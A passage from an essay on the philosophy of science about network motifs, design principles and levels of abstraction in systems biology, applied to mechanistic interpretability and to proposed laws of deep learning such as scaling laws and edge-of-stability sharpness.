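Many philosophers of biology think that explaining a phenomenon means describing the parts of the mechanism behind it, what they do, and how they fit together. In *Abstraction and the organization of mechanisms*, Levy and Bechtel (2013) observe that supporters of this view tend to emphasise the details of the parts. They argue that when a mechanism's behaviour depends on its pattern of causal connections, researchers can do better by leaving out those details and using tools such as graph theory to work out how anything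 with that pattern will behave. Their main example comes from research on network motifs.

On this account, the explanation for the delay in the arabinose loop does not include the chemistry of Crp and AraC, and different proteins in the same arrangement would cause a delay for the same reason. But the flagella loop has the same arrows and a different delay, so the "organisation" has to include the rule for combining the two inputs.

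Philosophers disagree about what kind of explanation this is. Boone and Piccinini (2016), in *Mechanistic Abstraction*, count abstract explanations as mechanistic, because even an ideally complete account of a mechanism leaves some details out. Brigandt, Green and O'Malley, in *Systems Biology and Mechanistic Explanation*, hold that design principles explain organisation and behaviour in general, but not specific mechanisms. *Design Principles as Minimal Models* classes design principles instead as minimal-model explanations, which show that most of a system's details make no difference to the behaviour in question.

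The type of explanation affects which evidence counts. A mechanistic explanation requires showing that the loop produces the delay in this particular cell. Kalir and colleagues did this for the flagella genes by comparing normal bacteria with mutants that lacked the middle regulator. A minimal-model explanation requires varying the details and showing that the behaviour persists. The bi-fan failed such a test because, in simulations, its behaviour changed with the promoter rule.

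Neither kind of evidence requires knowing how the loop evolved. Green, Levy and Bechtel (2015) argue in *Design sans adaptation* that biologists can ask what a circuit's design is good for, as a way to study how present-day organisms work, without making claims about adaptation. This is helpful for motifs because their origins are in dispute. Green cites a simulation by Cordero and Hogeweg in which yeast-like gene networks acquired an excess of feed-forward loops through mutation, without any selection for motifs. A loop that arose this way would delay its target as much as one that selection had favoured.

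In *The unity of neuroscience*, Levy (2016) looks for unity in network motifs, in computations that many neural circuits share, and in design principles. An older account tried to unify the field by reducing each level of description to the one below, and a later one described it as a mosaic of mechanisms, which Levy finds too minimal. Motifs could help unify neuroscience only if each meant much the same thing wherever it occurred. Motif counts from worm and fly brains don't establish this, since closeness between neurons could account for many of the patterns.

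### What constraints rule out

Different systems may share a pattern because they inherited it or because evolution arrived at it more than once, as with the wings of bats and birds. Green focuses mainly on what the paper calls constraint-based generality, in which systems resemble each other because they work under the same restrictions, which leave only a few arrangements possible.

Galileo's argument about bones is an old example. The strength of a bone depends on its cross-section, and so on the square of its thickness d. The weight of an animal of a given shape grows with the cube of its length L. For the bone to carry the same load per unit area at every size,

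d² ∝ L³, so d ∝ L^(3/2)

An animal twice as long therefore needs bones about 2.8 times as thick. This argument applies to mice and elephants regardless of how they evolved, but it doesn't explain how any particular leg works. Similar constraints limit the size of a church.

Gene circuits that adapt to a lasting signal are a similar case. Green describes a computer search by Ma and colleagues that found the same two designs, the incoherent feed-forward loop and integral feedback, as the calculation for small changes. A three-node circuit has nine possible arrows, including arrows from a node to itself, and each can activate, repress or be absent, which gives 3⁹ = 19,683 circuits. The signal can reach the output in 16,038 of them, and only 395 of those, about 2.5 per cent, adapted robustly. All 395 contained either an incoherent feed-forward loop or a particular kind of negative feedback loop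 that implements integral feedback.

Knowing the possible designs can be useful even when the detailed model is wrong. *E. coli* swims towards food by sensing changes in concentration, and its sensors adapt to any steady level. Barkai and Leibler built a detailed model of the proteins involved. Yi and colleagues then showed that this model contained integral feedback. They predicted that if experiments contradicted the model, another mechanism with integral feedback would probably be responsible for the adaptation, which they could not have predicted from the model alone.

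Yi and colleagues proved that robust adaptation requires integral feedback in linear systems, and they argued that this held more widely. The incoherent loops found in the later search are counterexamples to the wider claim, although the known biological examples seem to use integral feedback. When the claim is corrected to allow these loops, it still excludes more than 97 per cent of the circuits searched.

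### Too abstract or too local

A sceptic could accept all this and still doubt that motifs are useful. A pattern that recurs in bacteria, worms and language models has to omit nearly everything that distinguishes them, so it may rule out hardly any behaviour. To predict something definite, a researcher has to add the promoter rule, the thresholds and the lifetimes of the proteins. The result is a model of one system, and its predictions come entirely from measurements of that system. Motifs are not useful if every pattern is either too abstract to be informative or too detailed to be general.

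The table shows how this applies to the feed-forward loop.

| What the researcher knows | What follows |
|---|---|
| The arrows, with each gene treated as on or off | The loop cannot oscillate |
| All three arrows activate, and B's protein accumulates gradually | There may be a delay, at the start or the end |
| C also needs both A and B | The delay comes at the start |
| The half-life of B's protein, and K as a fraction of Y_st | The length of the delay |

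The sceptic is right about the first row, which applies to any circuit without feedback, and about the last, which requires numbers from one cell. The third row is harder to dismiss because it needs only one more qualitative fact about the gene, and its prediction then holds for every threshold K that B's protein can reach.

Even the length of the delay doesn't require precise measurements. In half-lives of B's protein, it is

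log₂[1/(1 − K/Y_st)]

The loop's delay is between 0.5 and 2 half-lives whenever K is between 29 and 75 per cent of the steady level, so a rough estimate of K is often enough. But if K is 1 per cent of the steady level and the half-life is 30 minutes, the delay is less than half a minute, which is too short to filter out most signals. A good generalization about the loop would therefore include a range for K.

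An experimenter can find out whether C needs both inputs without observing the delay, by holding A and B on or off in all four combinations and recording C's steady activity each time. None of these readings involves timing, so the experimenter needs the motif to predict a delay from them. This is true even if, as the sceptic might reply, the test takes as much work as observing the delay. The prediction doesn't carry over to an image classifier, where nothing accumulates, but a middle-level generalization can have such a limit as long as people state it.

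The objection is more serious for equivariance, because the equation f(g·x) = g·f(x) can be true of almost any network. Suppose a network's activity is different for every image, so that the activity determines the image. We can then define the effect of a rotation on the activity as recovering the image, rotating it, and running the network again:

g′ = f ∘ g ∘ f⁻¹, so f(g·x) = g′(f(x))

The equation now holds by definition, even for a network that just scrambles the pixels. So calling a network equivariant is informative only if we limit what a rotation may do to its features.

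Olah and colleagues did limit it in their main examples, where a rotation reorders the features in a family. A network that scrambles pixels would not normally meet this condition. If two layers each have ten evenly spaced curve detectors, a researcher still has to find the family, put it in order and measure ten of the 100 connections. The researcher can then predict the other 90 and check whether those predictions are wrong.

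A family of colour features needs its own ten measurements, because knowing how curves inhibit each other doesn't tell us how hues do. The motif gives researchers a form of description to try on each new family, and how much work it saves depends on how often that form fits. Unioning over cases has a similar weakness. Any on-off function can be written as a list of cases joined by OR, so the label is informative only if the network detects the cases separately before merging them.

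Some results in systems biology are both very abstract and quite definite. Green describes a theorem by Shinar and Feinberg about chemical networks that keep one substance at a fixed concentration however much material they contain. A small example has two reactions:

- A + B → 2B, at rate k₁AB
- B → A, at rate k₂B

B stops changing when k₁AB = k₂B. If any B remains, A must then equal k₂/k₁. With k₂/k₁ = 10, a total of 15 units settles at 10 of A and 5 of B, and a total of 100 settles at 10 of A and 90 of B.

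The theorem identifies such networks from their structure. This example has four combinations of molecules at the ends of its arrows (A + B, 2B, B and A), two separate groups of linked combinations, and one independent reaction, since the second undoes the first. This gives 4 − 2 − 1 = 1, the value the theorem requires. The theorem also requires two reacting combinations that differ in only one substance, and A + B and B differ only in A. The same test works for networks of any size. It identifies which substance will keep a constant level without rate measurements, though finding that level still takes measurements. The abstract description loses some content but still makes a prediction that an experiment could refute.

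### What carries over between language models

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks when a finding about one language model should apply to another. Trott places interpretability among the sciences that look for general claims rather than those that describe individual cases. As evidence, Trott quotes a passage from *Zoom In* in which Olah and colleagues imagine a "periodic table of visual features" if the same features form in every model. If they mostly don't, researchers would have to focus on a few important models and hope that these stop changing. Olah and colleagues also allow for intermediate cases, where "some lessons transfer between models but others need to be learned from scratch".

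Saying that two models have the same circuit can mean several things. Trott lists five kinds of correspondence between components:

- They do the same job.
- They are at similar positions in the model.
- They develop at similar points in training.
- They interact with other components in similar ways.
- They correspond to similar regions or structures in the space of weights.

Trott considers only the first of these necessary for two circuits to implement the same function. The others can strengthen the case, and each can hold or fail separately.

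As a test, Trott examined attention heads that look at the token just before the current one. The sample was 36 Pythia models, nine from different random starts at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. For a sentence of n tokens, a head's score was

R = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A(i, i − 1)

where A(i, i − 1) is the attention from token i to the token before it, and the sum runs from the second token to the last. The highest score in each model typically began to rise after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. The location was less predictable. In the smallest models, such heads tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Larger models developed them slightly earlier and reached higher scores.

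So claims about when these heads appear carry over better than claims about where they appear. Trott deliberately chose an easy case, with simple heads in models that share an architecture and training data. The study also measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions.

Motifs require a looser correspondence than most of Trott's examples do. The dog-head circuit and the harmful-request features, for example, have little in common except that each merges several cases. The more detail a description must omit for two circuits to match, the closer it comes to the sceptic's uninformative pattern.

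Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, treat the right level of description as a question for experiments. They propose changing conditions, such as the random initialization, and checking which descriptions still hold. For example, sparse autoencoders trained separately may find different individual features that occupy much the same subspaces, in which case the stable description may be in terms of subspaces.

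Looking only for what stays the same would favour vague descriptions, since they survive almost any change. Another principle that Hu and colleagues propose helps to prevent this. A researcher should say what operation a component performs and predict what disturbing it should change, where and when, and what should stay the same. A motif would be useful if it held across different models and predicted the results of interventions in each.

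### The case for universal laws

Other researchers expect deep learning to have laws like those of physics. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) call the theory they anticipate "learning mechanics". It would mostly describe aggregate quantities, as the physics of gases describes pressure without following each molecule. Their best-known example is neural scaling laws. Within a family of architectures, error on new data falls as a power of the model's size, the amount of training data, and the computation used in training.

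Another example concerns sharpness, which measures how steeply the error curves in its most curved direction. If the error along that direction is ½λx², where λ is the sharpness, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes x to

(1 − ηλ)x

When gradient descent with step size η minimizes the function λx²/2, the steps bring x closer to zero if λ is below 2/η and overshoot by more each time if λ is above it. In a network, the corresponding quantity is the sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss. In experiments with three architectures, the sharpness rose during training until it reached about 2/η and then hovered there. Researchers can check this precise regularity without knowing what any feature represents.

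These laws have conditions too. The result about sharpness comes from training on the whole dataset at every step, whereas large models usually train on small batches. No theory can yet reliably predict the exponents in scaling laws for realistic networks. Simon and colleagues want the limits of learning mechanics to be stated explicitly, as they are in branches of physics. Such a law would then differ from a motif only in degree, as Mitchell's view suggests. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) similarly treats scientific laws as mechanisms with exceptionally broad scope.

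The laws are broader than motifs partly because they describe less of what a network has learned. A sharpness of 2/η doesn't show whether a network recognises dogs or predicts text. Simon and colleagues accept this, and compare learning mechanics to physics and interpretability to biology. They think learning mechanics will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself, but could explain why features and circuits form.

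If so, researchers might eventually deduce a circuit motif from the mathematics of training together with facts about the data and architecture. In Beatty's terms, the motif would then count as a mathematical consequence rather than a historical accident. Motifs could still be useful, because the deduction would require an adequate description of natural images or text, and Simon and colleagues list a theory of natural data as an open problem.

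They also point out that the internal representations of different networks tend to become more similar as models become larger and more capable. This suggests that networks may be converging on common solutions, but Simon and colleagues note that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

The most practical results so far are narrower. With one way of scaling a network's weights and learning rates, the best base learning rate stays nearly constant as the network gets wider, so engineers can find it on a small model and use it on a large one. Simon and colleagues call such results "local theories", which help with one part of deep learning but don't explain a whole model. These theories are closer to Merton's middle range than to a universal law.
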